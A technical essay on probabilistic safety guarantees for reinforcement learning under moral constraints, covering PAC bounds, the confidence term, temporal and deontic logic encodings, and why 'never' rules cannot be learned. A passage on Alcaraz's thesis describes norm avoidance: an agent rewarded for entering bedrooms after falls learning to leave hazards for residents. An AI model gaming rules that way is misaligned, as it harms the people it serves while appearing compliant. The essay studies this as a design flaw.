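# Provably safe reinforcement learning under moral constraints: what probabilistic guarantees can promise and where they fail

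## What a probabilistic safety guarantee says

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a number called a reward and moves to a new state. Over many rounds, it learns which actions earn the most reward. It also takes harmful actions in the process, because it learns what an action does by trying it. Provably safe reinforcement learning adds a constraint on the agent's behavior and a mathematical proof about how likely the agent is to break it. The constraint may be physical, such as not driving into a wall, or moral, such as a rule about how the agent may treat people.

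The reward and the safety constraint are kept separate. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a miniature game of Pac-Man as a teaching example. The agent earns 100 points for collecting the food and loses one point on each step that doesn't collect it. The safety property is to avoid the ghost, which is not part of the reward. An agent that only maximises points will accept some risk of meeting the ghost whenever the risky path is short enough.

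The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities are called the dynamics of the environment, and "Markov" means that they depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which gives each state either a single action or a probability for each of several actions. An episode is one run from the starting state to the end, and the horizon H is the number of steps over which the constraint applies.

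### A robot in a care home

Suppose a robot must deliver medicine in a care home and may enter an occupied bedroom only if the resident consents. It starts in the corridor and has two actions. "Direct" takes the shortest route. "Cautious" moves slowly and often leaves the robot in the corridor to try again.

| Action from the corridor | Delivers | Stays in the corridor | Intrudes |
|---|---|---|---|
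| Direct | 0.97 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Cautious | 0.5 | 0.499 | 0.001 |

Delivery and intrusion both end the episode, so a robot that always goes direct intrudes in 3% of episodes. A robot that always goes cautiously takes another small risk each time it returns to the corridor, so its chance of intruding depends on the horizon. Over H attempts, that chance is 0.001 × (1 − 0.499^H) / 0.501, which is 0.001 for one attempt, about 0.0015 for two, and just under 0.002 with no limit on attempts.

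With no limit on attempts, the cautious robot also delivers 99.8% of the time, more often than the direct one. But it is slower, because each attempt succeeds only half the time, compared with 97% for the direct robot. A reward for quick delivery therefore favours the direct route, which carries thirty times the risk per attempt.

Anyone who has the table can do this arithmetic, and software called a probabilistic model checker does it for larger MDPs. The dynamics are then called "known", but usually nobody has the table. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) consider a case in between, where the designers know which transitions are possible but not how probable each one is. In the care home, they would know that the direct route can end in a delivery or an intrusion, but would have to estimate the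 probabilities of these outcomes (0.97 and 0.03) from a record of past trips. Dynamics estimated this way are called "learned", and any estimate from a finite record can be wrong.

### Probably approximately correct

The standard way to reason about that kind of error comes from Leslie Valiant's 1984 work on classification, in which a learner sees a finite number of labelled examples and must produce a rule for labelling new ones. Valiant required that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's error be at most ε, and that the number of examples needed grow only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ. Such a rule is "probably approximately correct", or PAC, where δ defines "probably" and ε defines "approximately". The guarantee needs ε because a finite sample never determines a probability exactly, and δ because a sample is occasionally very unrepresentative.

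An agent in an MDP has a harder task than a classifier, because its own actions determine what data it gets. A robot that never takes the direct route learns nothing about it. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, give a definition that covers any objective. Let V(π) be the value of a policy π, meaning the expected score it achieves on the objective. An algorithm samples N transitions from the environment and returns a policy π̂. The algorithm is PAC if, for any ε > 0 and any δ between 0 and 1,

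Pr[ V(π̂) ≥ V(best policy) − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ,

and it is sample-efficient if N is at most a polynomial in S, A, 1/ε and 1/δ, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The outer probability runs over the N sampled transitions.

Fiechter proved the first polynomial result of this kind in 1994, for an agent that can reset itself to a starting state, which most robots cannot do. Kearns and Singh (2002) removed the need for resets in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. When rewards are discounted for delay, their algorithm explores the environment, halts after a polynomial number of actions and, with probability at least 1 − δ, returns a policy within ε of the best from the state where it stopped. The polynomial also depends on the largest reward and the horizon. They noted that the agent must be able to observe the true state and that the states must be few enough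 to handle one by one.

Kakade (2003) introduced the sample complexity of exploration, which is the number of time steps at which the agent's current policy is more than ε worse than the best. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) calls an algorithm "PAC-MDP" if, with probability at least 1 − δ, that number stays below a polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and the effective horizon. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives the best rate, much improved since then, as S·A·H³/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. At this rate, halving ε quadruples the number of episodes, and doubling the horizon multiplies it by eight.

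These theorems are about reward and offer little protection to a resident in a bedroom. Strehl and colleagues point out that their definition doesn't limit when the agent acts badly or how badly it acts. R-MAX, one of the algorithms they analyse, is optimistic about actions it has seldom tried, so it tries them. If it needs 1,000 trials of the direct route to estimate the probabilities accurately, the care home can expect about 30 intrusions, even if the algorithm works exactly as the theorem guarantees. Kearns and Singh write of a learner that recovers from its "youthful mistakes" because later rewards outweigh early losses in the average, but later rewards don't make up for an intrusion.

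The PAC definition can also apply to safety, because the objective need not be reward. If the objective is to keep the constraint, V(π) is the probability that policy π completes an episode without an intrusion. With probability 1 − δ, a PAC algorithm then returns a policy whose chance of intruding is at most ε above the lowest attainable. In the care home, that lowest chance is just under 0.002 with no limit on attempts, so ε = 0.008 is enough to keep intrusions below one episode in a hundred. Yang and colleagues also proved that such learning is possible only for rules that can be decided within a fixed number of steps, so the robot would need a finite horizon. The guarantee applies to the policy returned and does not limit intrusions during learning.

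### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

A safety guarantee for learned dynamics contains two small numbers. The violation bound, p, is an upper limit on the fraction of episodes in which the robot intrudes. The other number, δ, is the chance that this bound is false because the data used to compute it were misleading.

Suppose the care home logs 100 direct trips and sees no intrusion. The standard calculation then gives an upper bound of 0.0295 on the direct route's probability of intrusion, with confidence 0.95. The true probability is 0.03, so the bound is false. A robot with this true rate completes 100 trips without an intrusion with probability 0.97^100, or about 0.048, which is just within the 5% that δ allows. The bound is too low by only 0.0005 in this case, but δ limits how often a bound is false, not how far it falls below the true probability.

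Engineers who assess safety-critical software have worked on this problem for longer than researchers in reinforcement learning have. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, separate uncertainty in the world from uncertainty in the assessment, and ask what an expert who holds a failure bound with less than full confidence should believe about the next demand on the system. In the terms used here, their argument takes one line. With probability 1 − δ the bound is true and the chance of failure is at most p. With probability δ the bound is false and, for all anyone has shown, failure may be certain. Hence

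Pr(violation) ≤ (1 − δ)·p + δ·1 = p + δ − pδ,

which is slightly less than p + δ.

Put in a bound of one in a million held with 95% confidence. The result is 0.050001, or about one in twenty. The million has all but vanished, and a bound of one in a billion would give practically the same answer. Bishop and colleagues work out the reverse case: to treat one in a thousand as the overall chance of failure, an expert who claims one in ten thousand needs 99.91% confidence in that claim. They call the result "disappointing", and at this stage of their analysis it is. (It improves once the system has a record of operation without failures.)

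A false bound rarely means certain disaster, and knowing how bad the worst case can be lowers the overall risk estimate. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the example of a newly certified system with a claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per demand, 99% confidence in the claim, and good reason to think that the true figure cannot exceed 10⁻³. The overall bound is then about 10⁻⁵, which is far below the 1% that would follow if a false claim meant certain failure, but still ten thousand times the claimed figure. If the care home somehow knew that no route intrudes more than 3% of the time, a one-in-a-million bound with 95% confidence would give an overall chance of about 0.0015, nearly all of it from the 5% doubt about the bound.

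Over repeated deliveries, p and δ also accumulate differently. Each delivery adds a risk of up to p, so 1,000 deliveries carry a risk of up to 1,000p. But the data were collected only once, and if they were unrepresentative, the bound is false on every night and in every home that runs the same policy. The chance of at least one intrusion in 1,000 deliveries is therefore at most 1,000p + δ. This is why Bishop and colleagues warn against using the combined figure in calculations over many demands. With a guarantee of one in a million at 95% confidence, the chance of 100 nights without an intrusion is at least 94.99%, but treating 0.05 as an independent nightly risk would put it at 0.6%.

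Bishop and colleagues treat the doubt δ as an expert's degree of belief about one particular system. In a PAC theorem, δ is instead the maximum probability that the sampling produces a data set that leads to a false bound. The p + δ limit holds on either reading, but on the PAC reading it is an average over the possible data sets. A home with only one log therefore needs some prior opinion about the robot to turn δ into the probability that its own bound is false.

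Fortunately δ is cheap to reduce. The scenario approach, a method from control engineering, chooses a design by optimising it against N randomly sampled conditions. For convex problems, *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) gives a sufficient number of samples, which in the present notation is

N ≥ (2/p) × (ln(1/δ) + n),

where n is the number of quantities that the designer can adjust. With n = 1, a violation bound of one in a million at 95% confidence takes about 8 million samples. Cutting δ from one in twenty to one in a million takes about 30 million, less than four times as many, and brings the overall chance of a violation down from one in twenty to two in a million. According to *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016), designers in this field commonly set δ as low as 10⁻¹². The same logarithm appears in the PAC bounds for reinforcement learning that Steier surveys.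 So a guarantee with a tiny p and a δ of 0.05 has usually economised in the wrong place.

### The general form

Guarantees of this kind differ in their methods and share one shape:

*If the assumptions hold, then with confidence 1 − δ this policy breaks this constraint with probability at most p over this horizon.*

In symbols, one probability sits inside another:

Pr over the data [ Pr over episodes (π breaks the constraint within H steps) ≤ p ] ≥ 1 − δ.

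For the home with 100 clean trips, the guarantee would be that, with 95% confidence, the always-direct policy enters an occupied bedroom without consent in at most 2.95% of deliveries. This assumes that the staff record every intrusion and that future trips resemble the logged ones.

Recent theorems follow this form with small variations. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses existing data, from earlier runs or a simulator, to build a shield, which limits the agent to actions from which it can still keep the constraint. With the stated confidence, the chance of a violation is at most p both during and after learning, which the older PAC-MDP results did not guarantee. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds an expected cost instead of a probability, though the two are equal if a violation has cost 1 and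 everything else has cost 0. Under three assumptions, its safety theorem covers every policy that the algorithm uses in any episode. The confidence is 1 − 2δ because the proof relies on two events that can each fail with probability δ.

When the dynamics are known, nothing has to be estimated from data, so the guarantee needs only p and not δ. Some methods aim for p = 0. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reserves the phrase "provably safe" for such hard guarantees, and distinguishes them from probabilistic guarantees and from soft constraints, which steer the agent towards safety without any formal guarantee. The care-home robot cannot have a hard guarantee, since both of its actions carry some risk of intrusion. Even a hard guarantee holds only if the model covers everything in the real system that affects safety.

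That "if" may be false, and δ does not include the chance that it is. If a home thinks there is a one-in-fifty chance that its staff miss intrusions or that next year's residents will keep different hours, it has to add 0.02 to p + δ, and more data of the same kind will not remove that addition. Such doubts add up quickly. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) analyzes part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, in which the conclusion depends on seven separate probabilities. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, each of the seven has to reach about 99.3%.

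## Writing a moral constraint so that it can be proved

Proving a guarantee of the form above requires an exact definition of "breaks this constraint", one that settles whether each possible run of the robot is a violation. The designer starts with a labelling function, which marks the states or actions that count as violations. In the care home, the label *intrude* is true in every state where the robot is in an occupied bedroom without the resident's consent. The state must therefore record who is in which room and who has agreed to a visit. Every proof assumes that this label is correct. If the sensors mistake a sleeping resident for an empty bed, the robot may enter and wake the resident even though the theorem still holds.

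With the label in place, the rule can take several forms. (The threshold of 0.01 is only an example.)

| Form | The care-home rule |
|---|---|
| Limit on expected cost | The expected number of intrusions per episode is at most 0.01 |
| Forbidden states | The robot never enters a state labelled *intrude* |
| Linear temporal logic (LTL) | G ¬*intrude* |
| Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) | P≤0.01 (F≤H *intrude*) |
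| Deontic logic | The robot ought to see to it that P≤0.01 (F≤H *intrude*) |

### What each form leaves out

Limits on expected cost are common in safe reinforcement learning. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, a benchmark of 98 simulated moral dilemmas, give the standard definition. A constrained MDP adds to the reward a cost C for each transition and a limit d, and a policy satisfies the constraint if

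E[ Σ γ^t · C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ] ≤ d,

where the discount factor γ makes later costs count for less.

The expectation is an average over runs, so good runs can offset bad ones. Suppose that each bedroom the robot enters adds 1 to the cost and the limit is 0.03. A robot that enters one bedroom in 3% of episodes meets the limit, and so does a robot that enters thirty bedrooms in one episode out of 1,000 and none in the rest. Without discounting, the limit still caps the probability of any intrusion at 3%, because every bad run has a cost of at least 1. Discounting weakens this cap because later intrusions count for less. With γ = 0.99, an intrusion at step 200 adds only 0.13 to the cost, so a policy can lower its expected cost by intruding later.

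An optimiser will also take as much risk as the limit allows. Suppose the robot earns ten points for a delivery and loses one point for each attempt. The direct robot then averages 8.7 points and the cautious robot 8.0. Under a limit of 0.01 intrusions per episode, an optimal policy chooses at random before each delivery, going direct 28.6% of the time and cautiously otherwise. The average risk is exactly 1%, but it is 3% on direct nights, offset by a lower risk on cautious nights. A bound on the violation probability also permits this policy unless the designer rules out random choices.

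A list of forbidden states is simpler. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) call this a safety specification, which requires every state in the run to carry only labels from a permitted set. The list can't allow small risks, and both of the robot's actions carry one, so no policy can be certain of keeping the rule. The list also ignores history unless the state records it, and it can't express a duty to act. A robot that stayed in its cupboard all night and delivered no medicine would enter no forbidden state.

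LTL can express duties and sequences. Its operators are X (at the next step), G (always), F (eventually) and U (until), so "G ¬*intrude*" means that the robot never intrudes and "F *deliver*" that it delivers at some point. A designer could also require that, after a refusal, the robot stays out until the resident consents:

G (*refuse* → (*stay out* U *consent*)).

This formula contains a mistake. In LTL, "*a* U *b*" is true only if *b* eventually happens, so if a resident refuses and never changes their mind, the robot violates the formula however well it behaves. The designer has to add "or stays out forever". A proof would not reveal the mistake, because it would only establish that the robot satisfies the formula as written, not that the formula expresses the intended rule.

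An LTL formula is either true or false of a single run, and probability enters only when the learner tries to maximise the chance of satisfying it. PCTL puts the probability inside the formula, which is why Makarova and Abbas (2025) use it in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their formulas have the form P_J(φ), which is true in a state if the probability of φ from that state lies in the interval J. The violation bound p and the horizon H can both appear in the rule itself, as in the table.

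A PCTL formula can hold at the start of an episode and still fail to protect a resident once that episode has gone badly. If 1% of episodes leave the robot stuck in a doorway from which it can only roll into the bedroom, the formula is true at the start of the episode and false in the doorway. A designer can address this by nesting the formula so that it must hold in every state the robot may reach, but this requirement is much stricter, and often no policy satisfies it.

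### Obligations and exceptions

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Makarova and Abbas use a version called Expected Act Utilitarianism, whose basic formula means that an agent ought to see to it that φ, where φ is a PCTL formula. Such an obligation holds if φ is true whenever the agent acts optimally. Optimality is measured by a second, implicit reward that stands for the moral point of view, not by the reward for deliveries, whose pursuit the obligation is meant to restrain.

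Nobody writes this second reward down. Makarova and Abbas note that defining it would be circular, because someone would have to say which outcomes are best, and the formula was supposed to do that. Their algorithm avoids the problem by checking only the PCTL formula inside the obligation, so the word "ought" explains why the rule is there but adds nothing to what they prove.

Defeasible deontic logic gives the deontic vocabulary more work to do. "Defeasible" means that a rule normally applies but can lose to an exception or to a stronger rule. In a 2022 paper, Neufeld, in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, argues that LTL suits straightforward safety constraints better than legal or ethical norms, which depend on exceptions and on definitions. A care home might write:

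- Putting an arm through the door counts as entering.
- Entering an occupied bedroom is forbidden.
- Entering is permitted if the resident consents.
- If a resident has fallen, the robot must enter, and this rule overrides the prohibition.

A program called a normative supervisor translates the current state into facts and passes these and the rules to a theorem prover. The prover works out which actions are forbidden, in time proportional to the size of the problem.

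The "provable compliance" in the title concerns one action in one state, given the facts. It involves no probabilities, which is a problem in the care home, where the direct route isn't itself an intrusion but leads to one 3% of the time. The designer must decide whether taking that route "counts as" intruding. If any risk of intrusion counts, the supervisor must also forbid the cautious route, which carries some risk too. Otherwise, it permits both routes.

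### What the proofs establish

Makarova and Abbas look for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy a PCTL formula. They assume known transition probabilities and consider only policies that pick a single action in each state. The algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the formula. It then visits each state in turn, finds the actions that keep the probability of success from that state above the threshold, and switches to the one with the highest value if that is an improvement. They prove that, without random exploration, the algorithm stops at a policy that satisfies the formula and that no permitted change in a single state can improve. This policy is a local optimum, so a better one may exist that differs from it in two states.

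The test for permitted actions is too weak to support even that. It compares the threshold with the probability of success from the current state, but the rule applies to the probability from the start. Suppose the robot must deliver without intruding with probability at least 0.95, and it first takes a lift that has a 4% chance of letting it out into somebody's bedroom. If it reaches the corridor, the cautious route succeeds with probability 0.998, so the overall probability is 0.96 × 0.998, or 0.958, which satisfies the rule. The direct route succeeds with probability 0.97 from the corridor, which passes the test, and it earns more reward, so the algorithm switches to it. The overall probability is then 0.96 × 0.97, or 0.931, which breaks the rule. An easy fix is to recompute the probability from the start after every change and reject the change if the probability is too low.

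In their experiments, Makarova and Abbas checked separately whether the final policy satisfied the formula. The larger of their two test models has six states and represents a robot on a grid that must, with probability at least 0.85, reach a goal without touching a hazard. By listing every policy, they found that the best permitted one had a value of 168.42. Their algorithm stopped at a local optimum after 13 steps. With random exploration added, it reached the global optimum in 42 of 100 runs at the best setting. They could see what the algorithm missed because a six-state model has few enough policies to list, which isn't true of a model of a real building.

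Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues took a different route in 2021 and put the ethics back into the reward, with a weight that is provably large enough. Neufeld restates their result in a simplified form. Give the agent a penalty each time it violates a norm, and let V_norm be the expected discounted total of these penalties. A policy is "ethical" if no other policy has a higher V_norm from any state. It is "ethical-optimal" if it also earns the most task reward, V_task, among the ethical policies. The theorem is that, if an ethical policy exists, there is a weight w > 0 such that every policy that maximises

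V_task + w · V_norm

is ethical-optimal.

An "ethical" policy is one that violates the norms as little as possible, which may still be quite often. In the care home, that policy always goes cautiously and intrudes in 0.2% of episodes. The theorem also requires exact maximisation, and the right weight, w, depends on the dynamics. With ten points for a delivery and one point lost per attempt, the penalty for an intrusion must exceed about 26 points for the cautious policy to score higher. If the direct route led to an intrusion 1% of the time instead of 3%, the penalty would have to exceed about 114 points. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compute w with a method that finds the best policy for every possible weighting, but a designer who doesn't know the probabilities can't work out w in advance.

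Neufeld avoids the weight by ranking the two objectives. The agent first keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the most rewarding of these. Under the same assumption, Neufeld proves that this also gives an ethical-optimal policy and that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies are ethical.

The experiment used a Pac-Man game on a 5 × 3 grid, with a norm of benevolence that forbids eating the ghost even though eating it earns 200 points. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and played 1,000 test games. "Supervised" means that the normative supervisor also blocked forbidden actions during the test.

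| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Trained with the norm (weighted or ranked) | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Ordinary learner, supervised | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Trained with the norm, supervised | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The agents trained with the norm still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. The supervised version shows that almost all of this was avoidable, so the learned policy was almost certainly not the ethical one that the theorem describes. The theorem applies to the policy that perfect learning would end with, and 9,000 games were not enough to reach it. The supervisor did better because it checks each action as it comes up, but an agent that had never trained with the norm played badly under supervision. Neufeld compares this to a car that learns that a road is private only when it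 reaches the gate. The one ghost eaten under supervision was eaten by accident, when Pac-Man collided with it just as it became edible.

Later work in this line has done more to make norms flexible than to prove compliance. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) replaces the single rule book with several advisers that represent different stakeholders and argue about whether a norm applies in the current context. The thesis lists formal guarantees under future work. It also identifies a problem for any rule with exceptions, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance, where the agent learns to bring about the exception. If a robot may enter a bedroom when someone falls, and is rewarded for entering, it has a reason to leave things on the floor for people to trip over. Every action might comply with the letter of the rules, in which case a proof of compliance would still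 succeed.

A related group of designs starts from moral reasons. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a delivery robot that has to cross a narrow bridge. A person on the bridge is a reason not to push past, and a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue. The robot learns these reasons and their priority from a moral judge who corrects it case by case. In this design, a shield can enforce a prohibition such as "don't push", but the robot has to learn rescue as a task because blocking actions can't make it attempt one. Proofs about the shield therefore cover only some of the robot's moral duties.

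In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) present a more general version for agents of almost any design. A moral module works out which types of action are permissible, a decision module picks the most useful action among them, and a guard blocks any action that isn't permissible. They argue that this separation makes formal verification easier, which is plausible because a guard that checks explicit rules is much smaller than a neural network. But they state no theorem for the architecture, and write that the achievable guarantees "depend heavily on the application".

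### Conflicting duties and impossible rules

Some rules can't be kept by any policy, and it is better to find this out before training. A model checker can identify these rules when the dynamics are known. For example, the care-home robot can't meet a risk bound of 0.001 with unlimited attempts, because it can't get its risk much below 0.002. It can meet the bound exactly by taking the cautious route if it is allowed only one attempt.

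Two duties can each be achievable alone but not together. Suppose the robot has one attempt, must deliver with probability at least 0.9, and may intrude with probability at most 0.01. The direct route meets only the first requirement, and the cautious route only the second. Choosing between them at random also fails, because the robot would have to take the direct route at least 85% of the time to deliver often enough and at most 31% of the time to intrude rarely enough. The conflict comes from the limit of one attempt. With three attempts, the robot can take the cautious route twice and then, if it is still in the corridor, the direct route. It then delivers in 99.1% of episodes and intrudes in 0.9%, which meets both requirements. This policy depends on the number of attempts made, so the state must include that count.

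When duties really conflict, most of the formal approaches rank them, and Rosen and colleagues do so with numbers. In one of their dilemmas, a trolley is heading for five people, and the agent can let it run, divert it towards three others, or push one bystander onto the track. The best policy is to divert the trolley if "cause no personal harm" ranks above "minimise harm", and to push the bystander if the ranking is reversed. Choosing the right ranking is an ethical question that the formalism does not settle.

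Rosen and colleagues turn the ranking into a single score by giving the higher norm a much larger weight. The weight depends on β, the smallest difference between policies that the designer considers significant. With two norms and β = 0.01, the weights are 200 and 1. This works for trolley problems, where the differences are large, but not for small risks. A robot that intrudes with probability 0.005 and fully satisfies a lesser norm, such as quietness, scores 200 × 0.995 + 1 = 200 before scaling. A robot that intrudes with probability 0.002 and is always noisy scores 199.6. The first robot ranks higher even though privacy is the higher norm. For rare violations, β has to be smaller than the differences in risk that matter.

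The reason-based designs can also leave a conflict between duties unresolved. Jahn and colleagues give the example of an AI therapist whose patient announces a plan to hurt themselves and asks it not to intervene. One rule requires the system to report foreseeable harm, another requires it to respect the patient's wishes, and neither has priority. The moral module then passes both options on as permissible, and the decision module chooses between them. It may base the choice on how serious it estimates the danger to be, but it may also consider its own task. The component designed for usefulness therefore makes the hardest moral decision, and the guard can ensure only that the system fulfils one of the two duties.

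Some duties, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations, apply only after another duty has been violated. For example, the robot should wait outside, but if it does go in, it should announce itself. Neufeld shows that the penalty scheme can't express this. Entering is forbidden either way, so the robot receives the same penalty whether or not it announces itself. An earlier version of the supervisor by Neufeld and colleagues filters actions instead of penalising them. When no action complies with the rules, its "lesser evil" mode scores each action by how much of the rule book it violates and recommends the one that violates least. This is a sensible fallback, but in this mode the supervisor no longer guarantees that the robot keeps any particular rule.

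### Why "never" cannot be learned

When the robot has to learn the transition probabilities, a PAC guarantee requires a finite horizon. Yang and colleagues call an LTL formula finitary if there is a horizon H such that the first H steps of every run settle whether the formula is true. They prove that an LTL objective is PAC-learnable in an unknown MDP if and only if it is finitary.

"Do not intrude in the next H steps" is finitary, because after H steps we know whether the agent has complied. "Never intrude" is not finitary, because although one intrusion would show that the agent had violated it, no number of nights without one can show that the agent will always comply, since it might intrude the next night.

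The proof uses two MDPs that a learner can't tell apart. Suppose a care-home robot is waiting in a corridor and must never enter the bedroom. It has two brake settings, A and B, and on either one it creeps out of the corridor with a small probability r at each step. In the first MDP, A leads to the bedroom and B to a charging dock, where the robot stays for good. In the second, A leads to the dock and B to the bedroom.

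In either home, a robot that always uses the right setting keeps the rule with probability 1, while one that always uses the wrong setting eventually breaks it, however small r is. Each choice that is right in one home is wrong in the other, so for any policy, the probabilities of keeping the rule in the two homes add up to 1. No policy can therefore be within ε of the best in both homes if ε is below one half.

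Now let the learner collect N samples. The probability that the robot stays in the corridor throughout is at least (1 − r)^N. If it does, the data are the same in both homes, and the learner can only guess. In at least one of the homes, its guess is wrong at least half the time. To keep the overall probability of failure below δ, it needs ½(1 − r)^N ≤ δ, or

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − r).

With δ = 0.05, N is 230 samples if r is one in a hundred and 2.3 million if r is one in a million. As r approaches zero, N grows without limit. A PAC algorithm must set its number of samples using only S, A, ε and δ, which are the same for every r. Whatever number it sets, some pair of homes requires more.

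Yang and colleagues extend the argument from this rule to every formula that is not finitary. Any such formula has a run with a loop that can repeat any number of times, after which the outcome can still change. For "never intrude", the loop is a quiet night. They build the two homes around that loop, and the same lower bound applies.

The argument fails if "never" is replaced by a finite horizon of H steps, because a risk too small to detect is then also too small to violate the constraint. The wrong brake setting leads to an intrusion within H steps with probability at most H × r. If r is below ε/H, either setting is good enough. If r is above ε/H, then (H/ε) × ln(1/δ) samples will reveal it with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 300 × H samples. Someone therefore has to watch the robot for about 300 times as long as the guarantee is to last, which means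 300 nights for a one-night guarantee or 300 years for a one-year guarantee, unless the samples can be split among many robots or collected in a simulator.

Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms for learning LTL objectives, in fifteen combinations of reward scheme and learning method. In the two-home example, they varied r from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000, and measured how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best. For each r, the success rate rose from near 0 to near 1 as the samples increased, but smaller values of r required more samples. A second test, on a grid with sticky cells and traps, gave the same pattern. The experiments add little to the proof, which covers all algorithms, but they illustrate a practical problem, which is that users who don't know r can't tell when they have enough samples.

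Alur and colleagues proved a weaker result at the same time, that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety specifications as a whole. Their proof gives one safety rule that can't be learned, whereas the theorem of Yang and colleagues covers each non-finitary formula separately and so also identifies the ones that can be learned. But Alur and colleagues show the cause especially clearly, with an MDP in which the best policy keeps the rule with certainty. If the estimated probabilities are wrong by any amount, the policy that looks best can be one that breaks the rule with certainty. More data improve the estimates without making the policy safer. Discounted rewards don't have this problem, because small errors in the dynamics cause only small errors in value.

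### Getting a guarantee back

The theorem applies to learners that know nothing about their environment, so one way to avoid it is to assume a known minimum probability for every possible transition. Then r can't be arbitrarily small. With a minimum of one in 10,000, the lower bound in the two-home example is about 23,000 samples. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues that gives a PAC guarantee under this assumption. Knowing which transitions are possible also helps. In the two-home example, it would answer the question immediately, since only one of the settings can lead to the bedroom.

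*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2024) uses a different quantity, the ε-recurrence time, which measures how quickly a policy converges to satisfying the objective. The number of samples its algorithm needs is polynomial in this time and the usual parameters. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem only because the recurrence time grows without limit as r shrinks. The difficulty is now in bounding the recurrence time, which the designer has to do in advance.

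The robot's own data cannot confirm any of these assumptions. If the smallest probability were one in a billion, one would expect a million steps to pass uneventfully. A minimum probability has to come from another source, such as the engineering of the brakes.

Another option is to accept whatever accuracy the data support. The algorithm of Ashok and colleagues (2019) runs for a fixed time and returns a policy together with its ε, but ε may be 1, which means that nothing is known. A third option is to soften the logic. In geometric LTL, each "always" or "eventually" expires after a random number of steps. Yang and colleagues conjecture that the softened objectives that behave like discounted rewards are PAC-learnable. If they are, it is because violations in the far future hardly count, which is also why discounting weakened the limit on expected cost.

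The simplest way to write a moral constraint is usually to state the horizon in the rule, so that everyone can see how long the guarantee lasts. But a rule such as "do not intrude in the next H steps" permits a robot to end its shift rolling towards an open bedroom door and go through it at step H + 1. The designer can mostly prevent this by also requiring the robot to be back in its dock at step H. The rule is still finitary, so a robot can still learn it with a PAC guarantee.

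## Deciding how much risk to permit

A probabilistic guarantee replaces "do not intrude" with "do not intrude with probability above p". The new rule permits some acts that may turn out to be intrusions. Philosophers have argued about this change at least since Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), because many moral theories contain prohibitions that hold regardless of the benefits of breaking them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the usual example: if it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, even to save several others, what should we think of an act with a minuscule risk of killing one?

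Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, considered three answers. The first is to forbid any act that might break the prohibition. This rules out both of the robot's routes in the care home, and nearly everything in ordinary life. The second is to forbid only acts that are certain to break it, which permits nearly everything, including the direct route. The third is to set a threshold and permit an act if its probability of breaking the prohibition is low enough. A violation bound p is such a threshold, so objections to thresholds also apply to probabilistic guarantees.

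### How permitted risks add up

Jackson and Smith describe a skier who is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save the ten is to shoot the skier, who may be doing it on purpose or may be innocent. Suppose that the rule permits shooting if the chance of killing an innocent person is below 5%, and that there are two such skiers, each above a different group of ten. The argument then runs as follows (the numbers are only an illustration):

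1. Each skier is innocent with probability 4%, independently of the other.
2. Shooting the first skier is below the threshold and saves ten lives, so the agent ought to do it.
3. The same is true of shooting the second.
4. The chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the agent ought not to shoot both.
5. But shooting both is nothing more than shooting the first and shooting the second.

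A risk threshold can imply that an agent ought to do each of two acts but ought not to do both, because their combined risk exceeds the threshold. Jackson and Smith call this an "especially implausible kind of moral dilemma" and reject thresholds because of it. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, since enough small risks will together exceed it too. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, compares the problem to the lottery paradox, in which it seems reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, but not that all of them will.

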